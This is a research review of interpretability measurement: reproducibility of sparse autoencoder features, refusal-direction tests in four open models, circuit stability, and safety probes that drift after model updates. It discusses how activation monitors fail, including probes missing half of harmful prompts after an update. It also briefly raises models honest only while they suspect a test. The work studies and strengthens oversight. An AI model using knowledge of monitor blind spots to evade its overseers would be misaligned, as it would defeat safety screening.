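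The problem is more serious when part of the activation lies in a plane and is equally likely to point in any direction there. An SAE could cover the plane with three features 120° apart. Rotating all three by 60°, along with the encoder, would leave the average error and the sparsity unchanged. But each new direction would lie halfway between two old ones, with a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to either (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). Both sets of features fit the data equally well, so which one the SAE learns depends on the random start.

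*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) adapts a theorem that gives conditions under which the dictionary is unique. If every activation is an exact combination of *k* features, no two such combinations give the same activation, and the data cover enough combinations, then any two dictionaries that fit the data perfectly are identical apart from order and scale.

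The theorem guarantees this for a set of *k* × C(*n*, *k*)² data points, where *n* is the number of features and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of them. For 16,384 features and *k* = 2, that is about 36 quadrillion points, but Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Far fewer points may be enough. In a synthetic test with 16 known features and *k* = 3, TopK SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000 points, although the formula gives 940,800. Nobody can check all the conditions for real activations, so Song and colleagues accept that agreement between runs is evidence of a unique dictionary, not proof.

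### Same model, same data, different seed

The standard test is to train several SAEs that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the same training text in the same order.

They matched features between two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing each feature with its nearest neighbour can instead give several features the same partner. They ran the algorithm once on the encoder's vectors and once on the decoder's, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

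About 30% of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Training more SAEs reduced the share of features without a counterpart only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

These percentages depend heavily on the settings. Overlap falls when the dictionary is larger or more features can be active at once, and rises with longer training. The Llama SAE had a larger dictionary and was trained on a larger model, so its low overlap doesn't establish that large models are harder to decompose. SAEs with an L1 penalty also overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier researchers had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2 using L1 SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

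Some of the unmatched features are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An AI model's written description of this feature predicted where it would be active with 86.5% accuracy. The feature's assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned that the first feature existed.

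Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the features a model "truly" uses. They attribute the differences between runs to the loss having many local optima where training can settle.

### What recurs when single features do not

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on a larger scale and got a more encouraging result. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the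 other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

To measure how much each group matters, they deleted features from the reconstruction and put the result back into the model. Unstable features are active less often (at 0.18% of text positions, against 0.44% for stable ones), so they deleted four unstable features for every stable one. Even then, deleting the unstable features only slightly worsened the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions, whereas deleting the stable ones did much more damage.

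This is good evidence that the stable features account for most of the effect on ordinary text. It is less reassuring for safety, because a feature that matters only in rare situations will also have little effect on average. Rare features do tend to be less reliable. When Song and colleagues sorted the matched features of two SAEs by how often they were active, the average similarity rose from 0.51 in the rarest group to 0.96 in the most frequent. If models have a feature for planning a deception, it could easily be among the rare ones.

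Gerasimov and colleagues also asked whether the unstable features lie in the same region of activation space in each run. They found the subspace (a flat region such as a line or plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions) that best captured one SAE's unstable features, and it also fitted those of the other SAEs well. However, the subspace is large: its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the features effectively occupy, was about 60% of the full space, against 80% for the stable features. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would already overlap considerably, so the evidence for a shared region is how closely the subspace fits across runs.

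Gerasimov and colleagues used a synthetic experiment to show how such a pattern could arise. They created 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, much as one would expect from the rotation example. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proven that real unstable features have the same cause.

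Their most useful result for validation may be a negative control, in which they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Almost no features reappeared across seeds, but automatic descriptions of the others could still score highly. A high-scoring description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned, and reappearance across seeds is a better test.

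### Consistency measured against chance

Researchers have measured consistency in several ways, and the choice can change the conclusion.

| Measure | What it reports | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean maximum cosine | Average similarity of each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary | Several features can have the same neighbour, and random dictionaries score well above zero |
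| PW-MCC (pairwise mean correlation coefficient) | Average similarity over the best one-to-one pairing | A good average can conceal many poor matches |
| Shared fraction | Percentage of features that encoder and decoder pair the same way, with both similarities above 0.7 | Near misses count as failures |
| Reappearance rate | Percentage of other runs that contain a match for one feature | A few runs give only a rough estimate |

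Song and colleagues propose PW-MCC and report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This isn't directly comparable to the 42% from Paulo and Belrose, because PW-MCC is the average similarity of matched feature pairs, while the 42% is the share of features that were shared. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, PW-MCC would be 0.80 even though only half the features were shared. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency for each design, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one.

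The studies disagree about which design is more stable. Song and colleagues ranked TopK and a close variant as the most stable of seven designs, but Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than the L1 design, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Differences in settings and in the treatment of rarely active features may explain the disagreement, but nobody has shown that they do.

An average similarity also needs to be compared with the similarity expected by chance. Among thousands of random directions, the nearest one will be fairly similar to any given feature. With 16,384 random directions, the best match has an average similarity of about a third in 128 dimensions and about an eighth in 1,024. An average of 0.3 would therefore be about what chance produces in a small model, but strong evidence of agreement in a larger one. The 0.7 threshold is far above chance in both cases, so chance can't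 explain the 30% on Llama.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived this null mathematically and used it to follow SAEs during training. On a toy model that does modular arithmetic, reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, when agreement between seeds was still no better than chance. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 passes, to 0.73, or 2.44 times the null. On Pythia-410M it reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the null. The higher multiple doesn't mean closer agreement, because the null is lower in a larger space. If the null was about 0.11, as one would expect for a few thousand features, agreement was only about 0.5.

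*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* similarly found that reconstruction could look finished while decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the null. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable effect of the amount of training data by comparing SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, a TopK-type SAE on Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference but shared only 2% of its features. With 50 million tokens, it shared 29%.

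Even those percentages may be too high. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose similarly warn that the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection, may appear to agree because they all started from one seed.

Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency as a standard measure alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their case is strong, because reconstruction evidently can't stand in for consistency, and anyone who deletes or amplifies "the" feature for a concept assumes that another training run would have found it. The main drawback is having to train an SAE two or three times. Song and colleagues would accept leaving the measure out for a one-off application if the researchers state this as a limitation. Ghosh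 and colleagues take much the same view, which amounts to fit-for-purpose validation, though they don't call it that. They say a researcher who needs only good reconstruction can use less data, while one who makes claims about individual features should check that those features reproduce.

The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability across seeds as a "practical faithfulness filter", but Song and colleagues caution that a consistent dictionary can give unfaithful explanations. They are right to be cautious, because consistency is the equivalent of precision in clinical chemistry, and a bias common to every run would not reduce it. Liu describes restarting features that have stopped responding, a training trick that briefly raised similarity to 0.89 before similarity fell below the level of ordinary training.

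### Matching features between different models

Two SAEs trained on one model describe the same activation space. Different models have spaces with different axes and often different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't use cosine similarity to compare a feature in Llama with a feature in Gemma. Instead, they run both models on the same text and correlate how strongly their features activate. Because models divide text into tokens differently, *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) groups each model's tokens until the groups cover identical text.

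According to Ognev and colleagues, this kind of matching finds partners for only a minority of features when the SAEs were trained separately. They instead train one dictionary for several models at once, using models of about a billion parameters from four families (Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, say, is supposed to mean the same thing in all four. About half the time during training, the four models jointly determine which features are active. Otherwise a single model determines them for all four, so that the dictionary also works when only that model is available. Each model's feature strengths must also help to reconstruct the activations of the other three.

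The joint dictionary explained 80% of the variation in the models' activations, while separate SAEs explained 83%. A typical feature's strength had a correlation of 0.79 between models, 1.8 times the figure for separate SAEs matched afterwards. For the same piece of text, about 59 of each model's 128 most active features were common to all four models.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026) found comparable overlap with a different method. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, they translated the activations of four models into a common space and trained a single SAE there. For the same input, two models typically shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The overlap was just as large for a fifth model left out of the SAE's training.

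These results weaken the claim that models have nothing in common to measure, but they don't show that the models arrived at the same features independently, because SharedSAE's training explicitly encourages agreement. Ognev and colleagues answer this objection by freezing the dictionary and attaching new models, including one released after the dictionary was finished, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. However, they train each new encoder to choose the features that the original models choose. The experiment usefully shows that a translation exists and works on new text, but not that the models discovered the features independently. All the evidence comes from small models, and most of it from English text.

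A match in activation pattern is even weaker evidence of a shared causal role. Two models might both have a feature that is active on legal language, yet one might use it to choose a formal tone and the other hardly use it at all. Ognev and colleagues scored features separately for what activates them and for their effect on the output. Between models, the activation scores had a correlation of 0.52 and the effect scores 0.48. A feature's effect score in one model therefore accounts for only about 23% (0.48²) of the variation in its effect score in another.

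Some individual features carried over more clearly. Amplifying the same feature could push all four models towards the same concept, although this never worked for features that merely detect a particular token. Descriptions written for one model also often fitted the others. But only about 17% of descriptions were clear enough in at least one model to be compared this way, so the comparison provides little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

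### Changing what counts as the quantity

Perhaps we should not expect the features themselves to agree. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, points out that thermometers can work by thermal expansion, electrical resistance or infrared radiation, and people still accept that they measure the same quantity because their readings agree. She proposes the same standard for instruments that learn from data, calling a measurement stable if different training runs give equivalent readings for the same observation, whatever their internal representations. The HbA1c methods met a similar standard, because calibration brought their results together even though they captured different molecules.

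For SAEs, one option is to define the quantity for a subspace. Let **U** be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The reading is then

*r* = ‖**U**ᵀ**a**‖²

which is the squared length of the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. Rotating the directions within the subspace doesn't change *r*, so any two SAEs that recover the same subspace give the same reading, even if they have no individual feature in common.

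Measuring a whole subspace loses detail. Suppose that two directions at right angles in a plane stand for medical language and computer code. An activation of length 3 along either gives *r* = 9, so the reading shows that something in the plane is active but not which of the two. A researcher could recover the distinction with labelled examples, but the labels would then define the quantity and the SAE would contribute little to it. A high reading would mean very little in a larger subspace, such as the unstable region in GPT-2, which takes up roughly 60% of the available dimensions.

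The other option is to define the quantity by its effect on behaviour. *PhysSAE* (2026) gives a small example from networks that solve physics equations. SAEs trained with different seeds learned quite different features, with an average similarity of about 0.35, but a measure of where causal effects were concentrated stayed stable when the networks themselves were retrained. In a language model, the corresponding claim would be that changing a certain part of the activation makes refusals more likely, which two groups could test without agreeing on an SAE dictionary.

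Researchers look inside a model largely to distinguish cases where the behaviour is the same, such as a model that is honest and one that is honest only while it suspects a test. An internal reading can't separate the two if researchers define the quantity entirely by behaviour they have already observed. The reading adds information only if it predicts what the model will do in situations they haven't tried.

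Claims that something is present in a model hold up better under either change than claims that something is absent. A single SAE can support a claim of presence if the feature passes its own tests, because it doesn't matter whether another run would have missed it. But a single SAE can't support a claim of absence, since a third of the features in the nine-seed experiment turned up in only one SAE. "We found no feature for deception" may only mean that this run didn't produce one. One early hope for SAEs was to list every feature in a model to establish that it would never lie. That would require a complete list, and the seed experiments are strong evidence that no single SAE provides one.

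A third possibility is to agree on one dictionary by convention, as US laboratories did when they adopted the diabetes trial's method as an interim reference. If everyone used SharedSAE's frozen dictionary, for example, they would report readings on the same scale, even if the choice of scale was arbitrary. But the trial's method had nine years of evidence linking its readings to patients' health, and no existing dictionary has comparable evidence linking its features to models' later behavior.

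The missing-analyte objection is therefore largely right about individual SAE features, even within a single model. It fails for the many features that recur, and for readings that agree even though the underlying features differ. Researchers have established a common scale across models for what activates a feature, at least in small models that they deliberately aligned. They have not established one for what a feature does, which most safety claims depend on.

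### The validation steps open to an SAE

A researcher can estimate precision by retraining the SAE with new seeds and checking how often a feature reappears. Random dictionaries and models with random weights provide negative controls. Synthetic data with known features provide a positive control, but it may not be commutable, since real activations may lack the tidy structure of synthetic ones. Outside bodies could send the same activations to several groups and compare their results.

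Researchers cannot yet estimate bias, because no real activation comes with an established list of the features it contains. They also cannot transfer a threshold from one model to another based on matched features alone. The remaining gap is easier to close. These studies measure how reproducible features are without specifying a decision that someone would base on them, so there is no requirement for judging whether 30% or 80% is good enough.

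## Refusal measurements in four models: when the same procedure stops working

Retraining an SAE shows whether its features recur, but a faulty measuring procedure can produce the same wrong result every time. Reblitz-Richardson, who argues that interpretability tools need positive controls, documented six such faults while studying how four open-weight chat models refuse harmful requests: OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Some procedures that worked on one model gave wrong or meaningless numbers on another.

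### Does refusal draw on moral knowledge?

The study examined whether a model uses its representations of right and wrong when it refuses a request. One test is whether the direction in activation space that represents refusal lies within the region that represents moral content.

To find the refusal direction **r**, Reblitz-Richardson took the model's average activation on requests it refuses and subtracted its average on requests it accepts. He found moral directions in the same way, using three datasets that pair moral texts with neutral ones. In one pair, a greedy dog snaps at its reflection and drops its bone in the river, while in the neutral version it trots home. The three directions, one per dataset, span a three-dimensional moral subspace. The test measures how much of **r** lies in it:

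*p* = ‖**U**ᵀ**r**‖ / ‖**r**‖

**U** contains the directions that span the subspace, as in the subspace reading for SAEs. If **r** has length 1 and components of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 along those directions, *p* is √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) ≈ 0.37.

Whether 0.37 is high or low depends on two comparisons. The first is with a null distribution of scores from random directions, drawn so that they vary in the same way as the model's real activations. A reading counts only if it exceeds the null's 95th percentile. The second is with a positive control, for which Reblitz-Richardson leaves out one of the three moral directions and measures how much of it lies in the span of the other two. The control should score high because the omitted direction is moral by construction.

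In OLMo-3 the test works when researchers measure the moral directions over the words of the text. The companion paper *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports 0.52 to 0.64 for the positive control, 0.26 for the null and 0.14 for refusal. Since the test clearly detects moral content when it is there, refusal's low score is good evidence that the refusal direction contains little of it.

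### A positive control below the null

The activation most relevant to refusal is at the last marker before the answer begins, which Reblitz-Richardson calls the decision site. When he ran the whole test there in OLMo-3, the positive control scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the null of 0.557. Because even known moral directions scored low at this position, a low score for refusal would not be evidence that refusal is unrelated to morality, though without the control it would have looked like proof.

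The cause is that activations at the decision site vary in very few directions. The participation ratio measures this:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one of the principal components, which are perpendicular directions. PR roughly counts the directions that account for most of the variance. If four directions each have a variance of 1, PR is 4²/4 = 4. If the variances are 5, 3, 1 and 1, it falls to 10²/36 = 2.8. If they are 97, 1, 1 and 1, it is only 1.06.

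Activations at OLMo-3's decision site have thousands of entries, but their participation ratio (PR), a measure of effective dimension, is only 14.7. A random direction in a space of about that many dimensions typically has √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45 of its length in any given three-dimensional subspace, and the positive control did no better.

As the companion paper describes it, the comparison is slightly unfair to the control. A held-out moral direction is compared with only the two-dimensional span of the other two, while the random directions are compared with all three dimensions. The typical chance score for two dimensions is √(2/14.7) = 0.37, so the control may have done a little better than chance. But it did not come close to the clear separation found over the words of the text, and Reblitz-Richardson is right that the test can't show absence at this position.

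The decision site is about as narrow in the other models, with a PR of 8.6 in Qwen, 10.2 in Llama and 9.4 in GPT-OSS. Yet in GPT-OSS the positive control stayed above the null, at 0.53 against 0.48. Reblitz-Richardson originally rejected any position with a PR below 30. He later dropped this fixed limit, partly because PR can't exceed the number of texts minus one, so a small sample can fall below 30 even at a healthy position. He now treats the positive control as the deciding check and PR as a warning.

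He corrects this by moving the test to a position where the control works, or by asking a different question at the decision site. For example, he compared the refusal direction at that site with a direction for moral judgement (approving or disapproving) measured at the same site. In OLMo-3 their cosine similarity was 0.10, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.41.

Reblitz-Richardson reads this as "active separation", which is too strong, because in 15 dimensions nearly 30% of unrelated pairs of directions have a cosine within 0.10 of zero. The companion paper also contains evidence against complete separation. When he deleted the judgement direction, OLMo-3 refused 74 of 100 harmful requests instead of 62, while deleting random directions changed nothing.

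### A null too high to exceed

In Qwen2.5, a single entry of the activation accounts for 59% of the variance, an example of a "massive activation". The largest entry accounts for 32% in Llama-3.1 and 1.4% in OLMo-3. The random directions match the variance of real activations, so in Qwen nearly all of them point along the dominant entry. If the moral subspace includes part of that entry, almost every random direction gets a high score. The null was 0.92 in Qwen, 0.36 in Llama and 0.26 in OLMo-3.

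Qwen's null of 0.92 was a sign of trouble because it is so close to the maximum score of 1. PR for Qwen's activations was 1.0, meaning that nearly all the variance lay along one direction. OLMo-3's null therefore can't be used as a general threshold. A score of 0.5 is almost twice the null in OLMo-3 and would suggest real moral content there, but in Qwen it is well within the range of random directions.

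Reblitz-Richardson's main correction is to divide each entry by its standard deviation, giving every entry the same variance. This raised PR from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. He also applied the correction to OLMo-3, which hardly needed it, and got the same verdict with and without it. That shows the correction does no harm in a model without the fault, but not that it gives the right answer in a model that has the fault.

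Standardising may not fix the test, because the verdict for both Qwen and Llama depended on which correction was used. An alternative correction removes every entry that holds more than 5% of the variance. In Qwen, refusal scored 0.20 after standardising, above the control directions at 0.10, but 0.21 after removing the large entries, well below the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment to the null can fix the test in such a case, and that the researcher has to change the prompt format or the position.

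### Parts that added up to three times the whole

Researchers also want to know which parts of a model produce refusal. In all four models, each attention head and each MLP (a block that processes one position at a time) adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A common attribution method measures how much each part adds along the refusal direction. These contributions should sum to the residual stream's value along that direction, but in OLMo-3 they summed to 3.05 times that value.

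OLMo-3 rescales each block's output before adding it to the stream, but the usual calculation omits this step. Llama does not rescale the output, so the same method gave a ratio of 1.0008. Reblitz-Richardson's automatic check had passed the faulty OLMo-3 result because it rejected only ratios below 0.90. He corrected the calculation by multiplying each contribution by its block's scaling factor, which brought the ratio to 0.9999. He also changed the check to reject anything outside 0.90 to 1.10. Laboratories use similar two-sided limits. *Analytical validation of a novel multi-analyte plasma test for lung nodule characterization*, for example, required diluted samples to give 90–110% of the expected value.

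The threefold error in the total was not uniform across components, so it also distorted their relative contributions. Suppose that before rescaling an attention block contributes 6 and an MLP contributes 3, and that the model scales the first by a quarter and the second by a half. The true contributions are 1.5 each. The uncorrected method triples the total and credits attention with two-thirds of it instead of half. In OLMo-3, the correction raised the MLPs' share from 23% to 38%.

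Attribution has an advantage over the projection test because a researcher can read the true total from the running model and measure the bias of the sum, which is rarely possible in interpretability. However, a correct sum does not validate the individual contributions, because their errors can cancel.

### Interference and matrix effects in the laboratory

Laboratories have long dealt with readings that depend on the matrix, which is everything in a sample except the analyte. *Development and Validation of an LC-MS/MS Method for the Quantification of Methenamine* gives an extreme example, in which raw milk reduced the methenamine signal to 15.3% of normal and beef muscle reduced it to 2.1%. A laboratory that calibrated the method in milk and used it on muscle would report only about 14% of the true amount. The researchers avoided this by calibrating in each material separately.

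Qwen's inflated null is a close parallel, because activation entries unrelated to the question determined what counted as a high score. The failure at OLMo-3's decision site is more like a limit of detection, since the test couldn't distinguish a sample containing the substance from a blank. The threefold overshoot resembles a wrong conversion factor.

The same substance can affect different assays in opposite ways. High doses of biotin, a vitamin people take for their hair and nails, generally raise results in competitive immunoassays and lower them in sandwich assays, according to *Spurious Serum Hormone Immunoassay Results*. A laboratory therefore can't assume its assay will respond as another does. In *Performance evaluation of the high sensitive troponin I assay*, researchers tested for interference by comparing samples containing added biotin or haemoglobin with untreated ones. For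 mass spectrometry, current guidelines require laboratories to check matrix effects in material from at least six independent sources, as *Untargeted and Targeted Cerebrospinal Fluid Neurometabolomics via Chromatography–Mass Spectrometry-Based Methods* explains.

In *2026 ETA guideline on interference in immunoassay measurements*, Campi, Feldt-Rasmussen and colleagues (2026) advise doctors to suspect interference when thyroid results conflict with each other or with the patient's condition. The first step is usually to repeat the test on a different assay. They warn that assays' susceptibility to interference changes as manufacturers redesign them.

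The checks for interference can also mislead. In one check, the laboratory precipitates antibodies with a chemical and measures how much the thyroid-stimulating hormone reading falls. It can fall by up to 70% even when no antibody is interfering, so Campi and colleagues say each laboratory needs a cut-off for its own equipment and population. Reblitz-Richardson's null likewise had to be recalculated and inspected for each model.

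The comparison with clinical chemistry fails at the positive control, because nobody can add a measured dose of moral content to Qwen. The held-out moral direction is the nearest substitute, but it may not be commutable, because it comes from short moral texts much like those used to derive the other two directions, and the model might use moral knowledge in a different form when it refuses.

### How much circuits change when the data are resampled

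Controls can expose a broken procedure, but measuring the noise in a working one requires repeated measurements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated the search for circuits, which are small sets of connections that supposedly account for a behaviour. Researchers usually patch each connection with its value from an altered input and measure the change in the output. They average these effects over a dataset, generally using a fast approximation, and keep the connections with the largest averages.

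Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its noun. They made 100 new datasets by sampling the original examples at random with replacement (bootstrapping) and ran the circuit search on each. They then compared the circuits in pairs using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

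The index averaged 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size shared about 72% of their connections. It ranged from 0.33 for a Llama model on one task to 1.00 for GPT-2 on verb agreement. Circuits agreed more when the researchers generated fresh datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80). Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual connections. But part of the gap may arise simply because a bootstrap dataset leaves out about 37% of the original examples and repeats some of the rest, so it contains less information.

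Some of the instability comes from the model's behaviour. When the researchers calculated effects exactly in GPT-2, a connection's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average size. When they used the fast approximation, the variation was often larger than the average.

The method's settings also affected which circuit it found. On one Llama task, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that had only three connections in common (Jaccard index 0.086). The circuits differed from the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs, so performance was no basis for preferring either.

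Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They also want researchers to justify their settings, try alternatives and vary the strength of the intervention. They tentatively suggest a minimum average index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Only GPT-2 on verb agreement reaches it among the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results.

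Stability is worth reporting, but a single limit for all circuits would be hard to defend. A circuit of seven connections fails if one is replaced, because the index drops to 6/8 = 0.75, while a circuit of 30 can have three replaced and still pass, at 27/33 = 0.82. Several of the Llama circuits had fewer than ten connections. The index also gives a trivial connection the same weight as an essential one, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

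### What has to be repeated on every model

Reblitz-Richardson's evidence comes from one research programme, and he demonstrated each of the six failures on only one or two of the four models. He also reports only the failures he caught. One of his earlier papers described a 7- to 15-fold difference in fragility between late and early layers, which shrank to about twofold when he accounted for the size of the activations. He noticed this when he reread the work after publication. His written checks had not caught it, and nobody knows how many other faults they miss.

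The evidence shows that a procedure can work on one model and fail on another, but it is too narrow to show how common such failures are. Even comparing models at the same layer number can mislead. At layer 16, Llama and OLMo-3 seemed to differ sharply in how they responded to adding and removing harmful content, with a gap of 1.03 on the study's scale. But Llama's decision was already fixed before that layer, and at layer 12 the gap was only 0.26.

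For any one of these models, a researcher can state the question in advance, run positive controls and a null, estimate precision by resampling, and report the smallest effect the test could detect. For attribution, they can also measure the bias of the total. They can't estimate the bias of the projection test, because nobody has an independent value for the moral content of a refusal direction. They also don't know how often the validity checks reject a position where the test would have worked. No other group has repeated the measurements yet, although Reblitz-Richardson has published the data they would need to start.

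Every new application therefore has to include the controls, just as laboratory applications include matrix checks. A null, threshold or error rate from OLMo-3 is not evidence of how the same tool performs on Qwen, and it may not hold even for OLMo-3 after an update.

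## Activation probes after a model is updated or scaled up

A company that screens requests with a probe trains it on one version of a model. When the developer releases a new version, the company can train a new probe, which requires labelled examples, or keep the old weights and threshold. Whether the old probe is still good enough depends on what the company needs from it. The company may only need it to rank prompts correctly, or may also need it to keep to a false-alarm rate it chose earlier.

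Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, used AUROC to measure how well probes rank prompts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the operating point, meaning the false-positive and true-positive rates at the threshold in use. After the same update, a probe can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

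### How well the ranking survives

Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks: detecting harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse (as opposed to safe ones that only sound dangerous). Duan then froze the probes and applied them to the models after each of twelve kinds of update. There were 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, task, update, layer and random seed.

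| Update | What it does to the model | Cells | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (five methods) | Stores its numbers with fewer bits, so that it is cheaper to run | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | Trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights alone | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | Adds those trained matrices into the original weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
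| QLoRA | Trains LoRA matrices on a model already quantised to 4 bits | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast makes sense because quantisation is meant to preserve a model's behaviour and fine-tuning is meant to change it. But the 720 LoRA cells are less evidence than they appear to be, because they all come from three sets of training data on two models. Merging the matrices hardly changes the model, so the merged cells are a check on the LoRA result and not a second sample. QLoRA may not be worse than LoRA, since Duan used it only for safety training, while the LoRA figure also includes general and privacy training.

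How often probes degraded depended heavily on the task. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the cells for personal information, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handle personal information, which may be part of the reason. However, the refusal probes stayed fairly stable after safety training, so training a behaviour doesn't always degrade the probe for it.

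Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells to test whether the updates had erased the information. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The updated models evidently still encoded the difference between the two classes, but no longer along the direction the old probe used.

A probe can remain accurate even after a large change in the direction it is meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models (trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants) and applied each probe to a chat model and a reasoning model built from the same base. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

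A probe's score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along the probe's weights. If the gap between the classes turns by 30°, 87% of it (cos 30°) still lies along the old direction. A gap of three standard deviations would shrink to 2.6 along that direction, and AUROC would fall from 0.98 to 0.97.

### A threshold set for 1% false positives

Shire and Kim trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful. They set its threshold so that at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts reached it, then replaced the model and changed nothing else. They did this for 16 updates between publicly released models and tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 headline combinations of update and dataset. They say a probe "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" if the rate falls by at least half.

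The false-positive rate rose most when the base version of Mistral-7B was replaced with its chat version. It went from 1.01% to 15.12%, so out of 10,000 harmless prompts the probe would flag about 1,500 instead of 100. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911. It changed by no more than that in any of the 18 cells, and all 18 probes were still acceptable by Duan's criteria.

After Mistral updated its chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that one probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, although its AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. Missed harmful prompts are probably harder to notice in use than blocked harmless ones, because people complain when they are wrongly blocked but not when a harmful request gets through.

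Shire and Kim ran the work in two phases, with very different results.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Six from base model to chat model, one between two base models | Four new chat-model releases, five single steps of post-training |
| Choice of updates | No surviving written rule | A rule fixed before any Phase 2 evaluation score existed |
| Input | Plain text | Each chat model's own message format |
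| Harmless prompts behind the threshold | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Failed closed | 8 of 9 cells | 2 of 9 cells |
| Failed open | None | 1 of 9 cells |

One of the two Phase 2 cells that failed closed was the step from a base model to its first assistant version, while the four later post-training steps left the rate at 0.78 to 1.06 times its old value. That first step also switched the input from plain text to a chat format, so the comparison doesn't establish that turning a base model into an assistant disturbs a probe more than later updates do. Shire and Kim decline to attribute the difference between the phases to the kind of update, because the input format and the selection method changed too.

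The paper gives other reasons for caution. In four of the ten cells that failed closed, the range of results over different splits of the data included values below a doubling. Three Phase 2 cells changed category when activations were taken only from the last position of the prompt instead of averaged. The cut-offs of double and half were fixed after the first scores had been seen. No model had more than about 9 billion parameters.

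In a more controlled experiment, the Mistral base model was fine-tuned on different datasets for the same number of steps. After 25 steps, the probe's false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with general instruction data and 21 times its target with a safety dataset. There was only one training run per dataset, but the result suggests that an update meant to make a model safer may be especially likely to push its safety probe's false-positive rate above the target.

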